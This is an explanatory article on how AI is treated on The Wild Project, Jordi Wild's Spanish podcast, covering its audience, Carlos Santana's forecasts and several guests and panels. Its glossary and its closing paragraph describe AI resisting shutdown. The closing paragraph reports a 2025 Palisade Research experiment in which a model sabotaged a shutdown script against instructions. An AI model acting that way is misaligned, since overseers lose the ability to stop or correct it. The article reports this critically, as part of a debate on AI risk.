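# Artificial intelligence on The Wild Project, Jordi Wild's Spanish podcast

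## The podcast, its host and its audience

The Wild Project is a Spanish-language podcast of long interviews and panel discussions that the YouTuber Jordi Wild has run since 2020. Artificial intelligence is a recurring subject. The guest who has explained it most is Carlos Santana, a *divulgador* (someone who explains science or technology to the public) known by the name of his channel, DotCSV. Other guests, the regular news panels and Wild himself have also discussed it. What they told the audience about AI, and how accurate it is, matters because the audience is large. The channel had about 7.5 million YouTube subscribers in November 2026.

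Spain's big radio stations give a technical subject much less time. In *Entre laboratorios y audiencias*, Vicente-Torrico and Moreno-Prado (2025) examined a full week of broadcasting, 672 hours, on the country's four main general-interest stations in autumn 2024. Science communication took up about 5% of that time, or roughly 34 hours, with more given to the humanities and health than to the natural sciences and engineering. An average episode of The Wild Project lasts 204 minutes, according to *The Wild Project* (2020), its entry in the user-edited database TheTVDB. One episode of that length wholly about AI would equal about a tenth of the week's science communication on all four stations combined.

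Beyond radio, YouTube has plenty of science channels in Spanish, but their viewers are already interested in science. Wild's guests include footballers, novelists and Twitch streamers, so someone who subscribed to hear one of them may end up listening to three hours on AI.

### From short videos to long conversations

Wild, whose full name is Jordi Carrillo de Albornoz Torres, studied psychology in Barcelona but does not practise, and he has little or no technical background. De Luis (2026) recounts in *De hacer el cabra en YouTube a entrevistar al presidente del Gobierno* that Wild started on YouTube in March 2013 with El Rincón de Giorgio, a channel of video-game sessions, reaction videos and parodies. With The Wild Project, in 2020, he went by his own account from making 20-minute videos to four-hour podcasts. He has named the American podcaster Joe Rogan as his inspiration, and the Spanish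 press now routinely calls him "the Spanish Joe Rogan".

Fanlore's *The Wild Project*, a page on a fan-run wiki, lists two regular formats for the show: a weekly interview called "1 vs 1" and a weekly *tertulia*, a panel in which Wild and a group of friends and colleagues discuss the news. Wild also occasionally stages a debate.

The interview is the best of these for a technical subject, mainly because there is so much time. A guest can start from nothing, back up when Wild looks lost and try a second analogy. Wild asks roughly what a curious viewer would ask. A regular guest told El Español's *Jordi Wild, del 'reto de la sandía' y votar 'sí'* (2026) that he is a great listener with no taboo subjects. (One listener complained in a 2021 review on Apple Podcasts' *The Wild Project* that he interrupts people who disagree with him, though a single review is thin evidence.)

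A lay interviewer cannot tell when a specialist is wrong or is presenting a contested view as the consensus, and usually nobody else is in the room to point it out. Wild can push back on a conclusion that sounds strange to him, but he will mostly miss a wrong figure or an outdated claim about what a system can do.

A long episode can still cover its topics only briefly. When the computer engineer and YouTuber Nate Gentile appeared in November 2021, the description of episode 95 of The Wild Project (2021) listed the world microchip shortage, the missing PlayStation 5s, dangerous hackers, how a quantum computer works, the best-value PC and the murky early days of Bill Gates. Even a long conversation leaves little time for each of these, and much the same is true when a guest discussing AI has to cover jobs, art, robots and the end of the world.

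In a *tertulia*, each topic gets even less time, and the panelists are generalists. Episode 186 of The Wild Project (2023) is a typical example. The panel discussed the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock that a group of scientists uses to show how close they think humanity is to destroying itself. The scientists had just moved it closer to midnight than ever before. The same episode covered Wild's second Esland award, a woman who travelled to Turkey for breast surgery and came home without teeth, and a row over a new M&M's character. A panel like this is good for showing how ordinary people react to news but poor for finding out whether the news is true, because the panelists respond to the headline of a story about AI.

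### The 2024 debate

On 8 July 2024, Wild released a staged debate titled "Conspiranoicos vs Ciencia" (conspiracy theorists against science). The physicist Javi Santaolalla and La Gata de Schrödinger, both science communicators, debated Mr Tartaria and Rimbel, who make videos about conspiracy theories. The format allowed rebuttal, but it also presented conspiracy theories as one of two sides in a debate with science. The show's own description, reproduced in an unofficial Audible listing, calls the event internet history and lists topics including men turned into lions, a cube in Antarctica, contact with extraterrestrials and the flat Earth. According to the description, both sides will give their arguments and their opinion.

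The recording lasts two hours and 19 minutes. If Wild said nothing and the other four speakers split the time evenly, each would have about 35 minutes to cover at least four unrelated subjects. Explaining how we know there is no giant cube in Antarctica takes much longer than the few seconds needed to claim there is one.

Three days later Wild released a follow-up of over an hour with Santaolalla alone. According to its description, The Wild Project's *POST-DEBATE CONSPIRANOICOS CON JAVI SANTAOLALLA Y JORDI WILD* (2024) covered the pressure Santaolalla had been under for weeks for agreeing to take part, his criticism of "scientific dogma", and the danger of uniform thinking among scientists. The description does not mention the lions or the cube.

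At the time, people questioned whether Wild should have held the debate at all. When he went on another podcast, La Placita Amarilla, the hosts spent about a quarter of an hour on the question, according to the chapter list in Video Highlight's *2x24 JORDI WILD*. There is a decent case for holding it, since conspiracy videos find an audience with or without Wild, and a debate may be the only time part of that audience hears a physicist answer them. The case against is that equal billing suggests the two sides are evenly matched, whatever the participants say.

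That objection has more force for AI than for the flat Earth. Most viewers already know that the Earth is round, so they can correct for the staging, but few know anything firm about AI. A debate with two people on each side looks the same whether specialists disagree about the topic, as they do about how soon machines will match people at most work, or agree on it, as they do on the basics of how a chatbot learns.

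### How many people watch

In November 2026 politicians showed more clearly than before how much they value the podcast's audience. Wild had tried and failed to get the leading candidates on the show before the 2023 general election. When he floated the idea in a video before the election of 29 November 2026, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, leader of the conservative People's Party, accepted within hours, and Santiago Abascal, leader of the far-right party Vox, accepted soon after. By Wild's account, someone very close to the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, had written to him the day before Wild announced the idea.

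Wild set the terms, which Tones (2026), in *Jordi Wild culmina su transformación en "el Joe Rogan español"*, reported in mid-October:

- He would interview only the head of each party's list, never a spokesperson.
- Nobody would see the questions in advance.
- Each conversation would last 50 to 90 minutes.
- He would edit nothing, and the candidates could not ask for cuts.
- If one of the three main candidates refused, he would interview none of them.

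By late October Wild had also signed up Ada Colau, the left-wing candidate and former mayor of Barcelona. Qué!'s *Jordi Wild entrevista a cuatro candidatos políticos* (2026) reported that the interviews would come out on 13 November and that two fact-checking journalists would be in the studio. Abascal pulled out at the last moment, and Wild ran the other three interviews. The Sánchez interview lasted almost two hours.

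Reviewers in both right-leaning and left-leaning Spanish outlets found Wild's questioning gentle. In the right-leaning ESdiario, Ibáñez (2026), in *Jordi Wild perdona a Sánchez las preguntas más comprometidas*, complained that Wild had promised a demanding interview but left out three court cases that were especially awkward for the prime minister, including his wife's. In the left-leaning elDiario.es, Sáenz de Ugarte (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo y Colau se internan en el mundo no muy peligroso*, wrote that nobody got hurt and that the candidates were delighted to reach voters with little interest in politics. Wild is unlikely to be harder on AI specialists, because the hard questions for them are much less obvious than those for Sánchez, which any Spanish journalist could have listed beforehand.

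At 11:40 a.m. on 14 November, de Luis found that the Sánchez interview had 4.8 million views after less than 24 hours online. Feijóo's had four million and Colau's three million. The journalist Sandra Sánchez (2026), in *Sánchez da la vuelta al marcador frente a Feijóo*, put the first two at 4.6 and 4.2 million the same day. Small differences like these are to be expected from rounding and from view counts that were still changing.

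As de Luis points out, these figures measure something different from the television rating for the prime minister's appearance in October on La Revuelta, a talk show on Spanish public television, which drew 4.38 million viewers. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that Wild has overtaken television. A television rating estimates the average number of people watching over the course of a programme. A YouTube count is a total of plays that keeps growing for as long as the video stays up. It includes people who left after a few minutes, can count the same person twice and covers viewers in countries such as Mexico and Argentina as well as Spain.

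Suppose, hypothetically, that the 4.8 million plays of a two-hour interview lasted half an hour each on average. The average audience at any point in the interview would then be 1.2 million. If the plays lasted an hour and a half, it would be 3.6 million. Normally only the channel's owner can see the average viewing time, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer. The same is true of view counts for AI episodes, where the early hours, when a guest lays out definitions and caveats, will have reached more people than the later ones.

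Wild can reach considerably more people with an election special, when the whole country is talking about his guests, than he can count on for an ordinary interview about technology.

### Where the episodes are

The show is primarily a video programme, so YouTube is the first place to look for it. The audio record is incomplete. In September 2024 the podcast moved to Podimo, a subscription service, where it has more than 136,000 subscribers, according to de Luis. The unofficial Audible listing has little after July 2024 except announcements a few minutes long. Podstatus' *The Wild Project* (2025) counts 309 episodes in the public audio feed, the latest from October 2025.

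Dates in these listings also need care. Audible's *The Wild Project*, the listing under the show's own name, dates episode 221 to April 2025, but episode 289 came out in June 2024, so episode 221 is evidently older than its listed date. Dates matter when the subject is AI, because a remark about what chatbots cannot do may have been fair in 2023 and badly wrong two years later.

### Five terms

A **language model** is an AI system that learns to predict which word or fragment of a word comes next in a passage. Developers train it on huge amounts of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on language models.

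**AGI**, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. Some speakers have an average office worker in mind and others the best specialist in every field, so two guests can give dates for AGI that are ten years apart while expecting much the same future.

**Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, because chess is all it can do. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly because they think an AGI could itself do AI research.

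**Alignment** means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because training rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what people wanted. For instance, a chatbot rewarded for pleasing users may learn to flatter them.

**Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A capable system with a badly chosen goal might resist being switched off because it could not reach the goal afterwards, even if it were neither malicious nor conscious. People could also lose control gradually, if they handed over so much of the economy to AI that turning it off would be too damaging.

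## Carlos Santana (DotCSV) on AGI, jobs and risk

Carlos Santana Vega was born in Las Palmas de Gran Canaria in 1992. He studied computer engineering and business administration there, took a master's in data science at the University of Helsinki, and in 2017 started DotCSV, a YouTube channel that explains AI in Spanish. The name plays on his initials and .csv, a common data file format. *Con la IA, la tecnología se va a volver mucho más amable* (Górriz, 2026) reports that he had more than 900,000 followers in October 2026, about an eighth of Wild's YouTube subscriber count.

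Santana's appearances on The Wild Project are hard to document. The main entry on TheTVDB counts 367 episodes up to February 2026 but gives only totals per season, and none of the Audible entries from June 2024 to September 2025 names him, so neither listing confirms an appearance. The views described here come from interviews and talks he gave elsewhere between 2022 and 2026, so they are not a record of what he told Wild's audience.

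### How a machine learns

Santana explained machine learning to Górriz using face recognition as an example. Programmers used to work out the rules for recognising a face and code them. With machine learning, the programmer supplies examples and the system finds the patterns. Most current AI does this with neural networks, which are layers of simple calculations loosely inspired by brain cells. In May 2022 Santana told Jot Down Kids (2022), a magazine for young readers, that engineers borrowed from the brain much as aircraft designers borrowed from birds, and that the results work very differently from the originals.

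He also explains some mathematics, even to children. He told the magazine that a derivative shows how much one thing changes when you change another, such as how much your final mark would rise if you studied an hour more each day. Developers use derivatives to train AI.

Santana's example stops there, but the same idea explains how a language model learns. The model contains billions of numbers, which developers adjust to reduce its error in predicting the next word. Suppose it gives the correct word a 10% chance. The usual measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, −ln(0.10), or about 2.30. The derivatives show which way to adjust each number to reduce the error. After one adjustment, the model might give the correct word a 12% chance, lowering the error to about 2.12. After enough repetitions over a huge amount of text, the model writes fluently.

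His account of how AI makes pictures went out of date much faster. In the same interview he described generative adversarial networks, in which one AI produces images and a second tries to spot the fakes. He compared them to a forger printing banknotes and a police officer checking them, each getting better because the other does. This describes the method well, and he presented it as one of several. But OpenAI had already shown DALL-E 2, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. This approach largely took over within months, so his comparison did not explain how most of the AI pictures people saw in 2023 were made.

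### His forecast about machine writing

Santana made his clearest prediction in that 2022 interview, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said machines were heading towards writing text that nobody could tell from a person's. He then told readers that an AI had written the third answer and invited them to reread it.

The answer is a few bland sentences about how AI is already all around us, in voice assistants, translation apps and Netflix recommendations. This was an easy test for the machine because the passage was short and general, readers had no reason to be suspicious, and Santana could have picked the best of several attempts. Still, it fairly demonstrated what was coming, and few people outside the field had seen anything like it.

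The forecast has held up well. OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate. By late 2026 a language model can write an email, a school essay or a product review that most readers would accept as a person's work. The word "indistinguishable" is a bit strong, since people who read a lot of chatbot prose learn to recognise its patterns, particularly in long pieces. But careful prompting can prevent many of them.

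It was also a fairly safe forecast, since the technology could already write a paragraph. Santana said this command of language was the AI advance that had amazed him most, because he hadn't expected it so soon. By his account, models had gone in about a year from becoming incoherent after five words to writing paragraph after paragraph in several languages.

He made a second prediction when Jot Down Kids asked which films get AI right. He chose *Her*, in which a man falls in love with a voice assistant, and an episode of *Black Mirror* with a similar premise, and said people and machines would soon form closer and closer relationships. He was right about that too, and such relationships have since become much more common, though Replika, a companion chatbot, had been around since 2017.

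### What he means by AGI, and when

In 2022 Santana used the older term "strong AI" for a system with the versatility of a person, who can learn a language, cook dinner and finish the day's Wordle with the same brain. He called it a much-desired goal that people were working on. He described the AI of the time as "weak" or "narrow". A system trained to tell dogs from cats, he said, would do it very well but would be useless for dragons and dinosaurs.

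Santana's 2022 definition of strong AI is about range, whereas AGI also has to match people in quality. A very versatile system could still be mediocre at much of what it does. One language model can now translate a contract, write a program and discuss a photograph, which takes it a long way towards strong AI by Santana's definition. Whether it has reached AGI depends on how well it does each of those things and how many others it fails at.

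The distinction between narrow and strong AI was already becoming hard to maintain when Santana described it. The models that had so impressed him could write on almost any subject in several languages, so they don't easily fit the description of an AI that does only one task. The dog-and-cat classifier was a fair example of AI around 2016, but by May 2022 it was a poor guide to what was coming next.

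Santana gave Jot Down Kids no date for strong AI. In October 2026 he was more urgent but no more specific. He told Górriz that people are bad at predicting the future but good at adapting to it, so they quickly get used to new things and don't notice how much has changed. He argued that anyone who extends the pace of recent years into the next few can see that the world is going to change enormously.

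In 2022, extending the trend would have served people better than intuition. Even Santana, who followed the field for a living, was surprised by language models. But "the world will change enormously" is too vague to check against what has happened since, unlike a forecast that an AI will do all of an accountant's work, to the same standard, by 2029. His argument also depends on the pace continuing, which the trend can't guarantee. And if people are poor at predicting the future, those who extend trends presumably are too.

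He was much firmer about consciousness. Asked in 2022 whether we would ever see a conscious AI, he said probably not, though he added that he was used to the field surprising him. Progress had been spectacular, but he didn't think it was leading towards consciousness, which he considers very different from intelligence. He also asked how we would know if an AI were conscious. That question weakens his answer, because without a test for consciousness it is hard to be confident that AI is getting no closer to it.

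### Jobs

Santana described to Jot Down Kids one way AI would change work. Once machines understand language, he said, people will be able to control any program by telling it what they want. He imagined asking his video editing software to cut ten seconds or turn up the volume on track three, without touching the mouse. He did not tell Jot Down Kids which jobs AI would automate first.

This has largely come true. Several video editors now have assistants that take commands like these, and AI agents (systems that carry out steps on a computer by themselves) can operate much ordinary software. Santana still held this idea four years later, when the headline of Górriz's interview quoted him as saying that AI will make technology much friendlier and more accessible.

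Friendlier software helps people who have never edited a video, but it may not help those who earn a living by knowing where all the buttons are. Suppose an editor spends ten hours on a video, six operating the software and four deciding what the film should look like. If AI cuts the six hours to one, the video takes five hours. Clients could then order twice as many videos and keep every editor busy, or order the same number and need half as many editors. Santana's example shows how the work gets faster, but the effect on jobs depends on how much more video people want when it is cheaper.

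The same goes for pay. If anyone can operate the software, editors will have to compete on taste and judgement, where beginners are usually weakest.

In 2022 he gave young readers advice on learning to program, which he split into two skills. The first is breaking a problem into parts and working out a procedure that solves it, for which he suggested Scratch, a visual language for beginners. The second is translating the procedure into a language the computer understands, for which he suggested Python. The first half of this advice has aged better. Language models are now very good at turning a clear description into Python, so a beginner gains less from being able to do it by hand. But someone still has to decide what the program should do and notice when it does something else, and it is hard to get good at that without writing some code.

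By November 2025 he was discussing which abilities AI might cause to atrophy. This was one of the topics of *AI, Beyond the Hype* (2025), a podcast episode from the Andalusian AI research institute DaSCI on which he was the guest. For jobs, this is mostly a problem of training. A junior programmer who has AI write everything may produce more in the first year but five years later lack the experience to check the AI's work.

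### Risks, and the objections to his view

In 2022, Santana explained bias more fully than any other risk. He asked readers to imagine a chest surgeon with twenty years' experience who saves a patient after a seven-hour operation, and guessed that most would picture a man. AI learns the same bias from the text people write. He noted that Google Translate used to translate "doctor" into the masculine form in Spanish and "nurse" into the feminine.

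His main remedy, that developers should design neutral algorithms free of outside influence, does not fit this explanation, because a neutral algorithm will still learn a bias that comes from the data. Google improved the translations by intervening to make the program offer both the masculine and the feminine form, a change Santana mentioned. He also called for tests of how algorithms affect people, which is a better remedy because tests can catch unintended bias.

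Santana said little about the wider dangers. He said that new technology brings threats as well as opportunities, and that everyone working on AI should accept a well-defined ethical framework. The interview didn't cover disinformation, concentration of power or loss of control, which is a reasonable choice for an interview for children. Loss of control doesn't depend on consciousness, though. Because conscious machines were the only fear familiar from films that he addressed, a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that AI won't get out of hand if it doesn't become conscious.

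Jon Hernández, another Spanish *divulgador* who specialises in AI, is more worried. On La Fórmula Podcast he said that we are creating a technology we don't understand, and he warned about the lack of regulation (Hadad, 2026, *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo*). Santana's own account of machine learning helps explain the first point, although Hernández was not answering him. Programmers who wrote the rules for recognising a face could read them back to find a mistake, but when a system finds its own patterns, the rules are spread over billions of numbers, and even its developers can only partly work out why it did what it did.

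Hernández's complaint about regulation is a stronger objection to Santana's 2022 position. A voluntary framework works as long as all the companies keep to it, and a company that thinks a rival is about to overtake it has a strong reason to break it. Santana did not say in that interview who would enforce the framework or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objects instead to the idea that AI's course is already set. In a podcast from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, she argued that people decide what to build and who benefits. Extending the trend, as Santana does, can make those decisions hard to see, so that people prepare for a change without realizing they might still have a say in it.

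Santana's history of the field supports Dignum's point. He told Jot Down Kids that the modern AI boom began with the researcher Fei-Fei Li, whose team assembled an enormous collection of images and ran a competition to classify them. A neural network beat the other entries by a wide margin, and universities and companies became interested again. He said we would not be where we are today if Li's team had not built the collection. But although choices made the trend, one country or company that chooses differently may not change it much if its competitors carry on.

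Other sceptics doubt that the pace of progress will last. The DaSCI episode covered two versions of this doubt: an "AI winter", as in past periods when funding dried up after researchers had promised too much, and a bubble in AI investment. A bubble could burst without the technology having failed, as happened to internet companies in 2000. Because training the largest models is very expensive, a crash would probably still slow progress, which would weaken forecasts based on the last few years.

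Santana addressed the charge of hype in a talk at the University of Murcia on 12 November 2026, titled "The future of AI: beyond the hype". He urged the audience of more than 300 students and professionals to get past their initial amazement and separate current promises from the technology's real potential, according to *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves* (Universidad de Murcia, 2026). He was similarly cautious in 2022, when Jot Down Kids asked him about combining AI with quantum computing. He said nobody knew whether AI's algorithms were among the problems a quantum computer would speed up.

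## Other guests, the news panels and Jordi Wild's own view

Apart from Santana, the guest with the clearest link to AI is Jesús Martín-Fernández, a brain surgeon. He returned to the podcast on 31 March 2024 for episode 275, on the brain, which lasted about two and three-quarter hours. The episode description introduces him as one of the best neurosurgeons in the world and lists AI among several topics, including how neuroscience explains an exorcism and whether surgery could make us more intelligent.

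There is no confirmed appearance on The Wild Project by Jon Hernández, the worried *divulgador* whose warnings Hadad took from another podcast.

### Sentient machines and uploaded minds

The description of episode 275 includes the question of whether AIs could reach our level as sentient beings, meaning beings that can feel things such as pain or pleasure. It doesn't give Martín-Fernández's answer.

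A neurosurgeon is well placed to discuss how experience depends on the human brain. Surgeons sometimes operate on awake patients, applying a small current to one spot on the brain and noting whether the patient stops talking or reports a sensation. This provides very good evidence about humans, but it's much less help with a machine because the method relies on believing what the patient reports. A language model has learned from millions of people's descriptions of their feelings, so it can produce convincing descriptions whether or not it feels anything.

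Specialists disagree about whether machines could be conscious because they disagree about what consciousness is. According to global workspace theory, consciousness depends on how information flows. The brain selects some information and makes it available to many specialised processes at once, and a computer could in principle do the same. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another, so they conclude that an ordinary computer has practically none, even when it runs a perfect simulation of a brain. Nobody has yet found an experiment that settles the matter.

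The description also mentions the possibility of moving our consciousness to a hard disk to live forever, and the episode's title refers to "overcoming death" through neuroscience. Such a transfer would require at least recording a brain's structure in enough detail and then running a simulation of it on a computer.

The first step is a very long way off for people. Later in 2024, researchers published a complete map of the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. The researchers made the map by cutting a dead fly's brain into extremely thin slices and photographing them with an electron microscope. The map shows which neurons connect to which, but leaves out much of what a simulation would need, such as how the connections change as the animal learns.

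Even a perfect copy might not let a person survive. If the scan left the original person alive, two people would have the same memories, and one of them would still die. Whether the copy would feel anything depends on the same dispute about consciousness.

### Neuralink and the *tertulias*

The title of the Martín-Fernández episode also mentions Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. Wild's panel had discussed the company's first human patient seven weeks earlier, on 13 February 2024. According to the description of episode 263 of The Wild Project (2024), the other news included Nayib Bukele's re-election as president of El Salvador with more than 80% of the vote, an airline that weighed its passengers, and Wild's fighting tournament, which had featured a three-against-one fight.

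Musk had announced the operation in a short post two weeks before the panel, saying that the patient was recovering well and that the first signals were promising. Neuralink didn't introduce the patient, Noland Arbaugh, until March, when he played chess on a computer by thinking about moving the cursor. In February, a panelist could reasonably have been excited or sceptical, but nobody outside the company could have known how well the implant worked.

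According to the description, the device is the first brain chip in a human, but it was only Neuralink's first. In 2004 surgeons in the United States implanted a brain chip called BrainGate in Matthew Nagle, who was paralysed from the neck down, and he used it to move a cursor and open emails. Neuralink's advance was to put more electrodes in a wireless device that sits entirely under the skin.

These implants do use machine learning. Suppose one brain cell fires 40 times a second when a patient imagines moving his hand to the right and 10 times when he imagines moving it to the left. A reading of 35 suggests he wants to go right. One cell is unreliable, so the software combines the signals from many. It learns how much weight to give each one from examples in which the patient tries to make a known movement. Neuralink's device has about 1,000 electrodes, or one for every 86 million neurons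 in the brain. That is enough to steer a cursor but reveals very little about what else the patient is thinking, so the device isn't an early version of mind uploading.

Musk has also presented Neuralink as a way for people to keep up with AI. This argument is odd because the current device helps a paralysed person do what others do with a mouse, and AI's main advantages over people are unrelated to how fast a person can move a cursor.

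AI isn't guaranteed a place in a *tertulia* even when it is in the news constantly. Audible carries the description of the panel that opened the new season in September 2025, with Wild's companions Salva and Albert. It lists six stories:

- people who want to destroy Labubu dolls because they consider them satanic
- whether reading makes you a better person
- an advertisement with the actress Sydney Sweeney
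- a song by the footballer Sergio Ramos
- a streamer who died during a live broadcast
- Donald Trump asking supporters for money "to get to heaven"

The list ends with "and much more", so AI may have come up anyway. But the panel evidently likes stories that are strange or funny and need no explanation, such as one about a brain implant. A new language model that is somewhat better at programming isn't that kind of story, although it may matter more to viewers' jobs.

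The description of Nate Gentile's 2021 interview doesn't mention AI either, although two of its subjects, chip supply and hacking, have since become important to AI. Developers train language models on huge numbers of specialised chips, and attackers now use those models to find weaknesses in software.

### The election interviews

It is unclear whether Wild asked Sánchez, Feijóo or Colau about AI in November 2026. Press coverage focused mostly on other topics. On the morning the Sánchez interview came out, Libertad Digital's *Jordi Wild entrevista a Sánchez* (2026) suggested that Wild would have asked about corruption cases around the prime minister's party and family, and about complaints over transport and housing. The site's headline on the Feijóo interview mentioned pensions, Vox and Isabel Díaz Ayuso, the president of the Madrid region and a member of Feijóo's party.

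Coverage like this is a poor guide to what a long interview contains. Wild skipped the court cases that Ibáñez wanted him to raise, so Libertad Digital's expectation was at least partly wrong. A few minutes on AI could easily have gone unreported.

AI would have been a natural follow-up to the pensions question. Spain funds pensions mainly from the contributions of current workers and their employers. If a company uses AI to replace ten employees who each earn €30,000, and contributions were 28% of their pay, the pension system loses €84,000 a year unless those people find other work. The company may well pay more tax on higher profits, but a government would have to decide to spend that money on pensions. A candidate who promises to protect pensions therefore needs some idea of how AI will affect employment.

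### Wild's bunker

On 23 November 2026, Qué!'s *Jordi Wild construye un búnker a prueba de bombas* reported that Wild said he is building a bomb-proof bunker at his new house, with an Irish pub, a concert room and a refuge in case AI gets out of control.

It's hard to tell how serious he was. Qué!'s summary paraphrases him, so his tone is lost, and the pub makes the shelter sound more like a basement for parties. But he might have wanted the basement anyway and also sincerely thought it could be useful one day. People insure their homes against fire without expecting one, and someone could likewise build a shelter while thinking an AI disaster is very unlikely.

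He also had a reason to want attention that day, because in the evening he made his first appearance on El Hormiguero, a popular Antena 3 talk show, to present his first novel and talk about the most surprising moments of his podcast (Fernández Ferreira, 2026, *Disfruta de la entrevista completa a Jordi Wild en El Hormiguero*). Qué! published the bunker story nearly three hours before Antena 3 posted that interview, so he probably made the remark somewhere else.

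Wealthier people than Wild are making similar preparations. *Silicon Valley se prepara para una posible catástrofe* (Handley, 2026) described technology executives with survival kits and private refuges. They fear that AI will help attackers shut down essential services, a more specific fear than the one in Qué!'s summary. *Silicon Valley está abrazando el preparacionismo* (Andrés, 2026) introduced the same trend with the example of supermarket refrigerators, which people barely notice until an attack hits the systems behind them.

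These preparations suggest that the executives mean what they say, since they don't need private refuges to sell software. But they don show how likely the executives think a disaster is. Someone with a billion dollars who spends five million on a refuge has spent 0.5% of their fortune, which could seem sensible even if the chance of needing the refuge were 1%.

A shelter would be of some use after a cyberattack on the power grid. On 28 April 2025, a blackout hit almost all of mainland Spain and left many homes without electricity for most of the day. The cause was a runaway rise in grid voltage, not an attack, but trains stopped, card payments failed and people went looking for battery radios, much as they would after an attack. In an emergency like that, people need water, food, a torch and some cash rather than bomb-proof walls. A month before the blackout, the European Commission had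 advised households to keep enough supplies for at least 72 hours.

The refuge would be much less useful if AI got out of control. Supplies run out, and there is no reason to expect that people would regain control while Wild was sheltering. If they lost control gradually, it would also be unclear when he should enter the refuge.

As a YouTuber, Wild has a more immediate reason to worry, which is that someone could use AI to impersonate him. Qué! also ran a story that day about AI copies of musicians and creators spreading on YouTube and TikTok. Thousands of hours of good recordings are available for cloning Wild's face and voice, and a fake Wild recommending an investment could harm viewers who trust him.

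### Whether the warnings are marketing

In September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, Spanish media argued about how to take such warnings. Some broadcasters treated them as self-interested, while some experts thought they were partly warranted. The best reason for suspicion is that a company can benefit from warning that its product may become too powerful to control. The warning advertises the product's power to investors, and a company in the lead has the most to gain from rules that stop others catching up. But the problem exists whatever the companies' motives, which is the best reason to take the warnings seriously. Developers only partly understand why their systems do what they do, and people with no AI product to sell are also worried.

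The sceptics are right that companies have a commercial motive for the warnings, although it's less clear whether warnings help them overall. Warnings may attract investors, but they also frighten customers and invite regulation. Companies with a dangerous product have often played down the danger. For decades, tobacco companies publicly denied that smoking caused cancer.

More importantly, a motive for giving a warning doesn't prove that the warning is false. A company that sells burglar alarms has an interest in making you worry about burglars, but burglaries still happen. The motive does affect how much you learn from hearing the warning.

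Suppose that 20 of 100 new AI systems are dangerous, and that companies issue warnings for 90% of the dangerous ones and, because warnings are good publicity, for 60% of the safe ones. That makes 18 true warnings and 48 false ones, so a company's warning raises the chance that a system is dangerous only slightly, from 20% to about 27% (18 out of 66). If independent researchers issue warnings for half of the dangerous systems and a tenth of the safe ones, they give 10 true warnings and 8 false ones, so a warning from them raises the chance to about 56%.

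If companies warned about every system, you would learn nothing from their warnings and the chance would stay at 20%. It would fall below 20% only if companies warned about safe systems more often than dangerous ones. So the broadcasters' argument is a good reason to give a chief executive's warning less weight, but not a reason to think that AI is safe.

It also makes sense to look for people with less to gain. Genbeta's *Un investigador de IA advierte ante el Ayuntamiento de Nueva York* (2026) reported that an AI researcher had told New York's city government that "we are competing to create and develop our own adversary". The article added that the race to build more advanced systems worries a large share of the researchers who have worked on it. Researchers can have interests of their own, since some hold shares in AI companies and others need donations to study the dangers.

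Experiments that other people can repeat are better still, because they don't require trust in anyone's motives. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, gave AI models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. One OpenAI model sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. Palisade raises money to study this kind of risk, so it had a motive to find something alarming, but it published its transcripts for anyone to check. The experiment doesn't show that such a model could escape human control in the real world, where switching it off doesn't depend on a script that it can edit.
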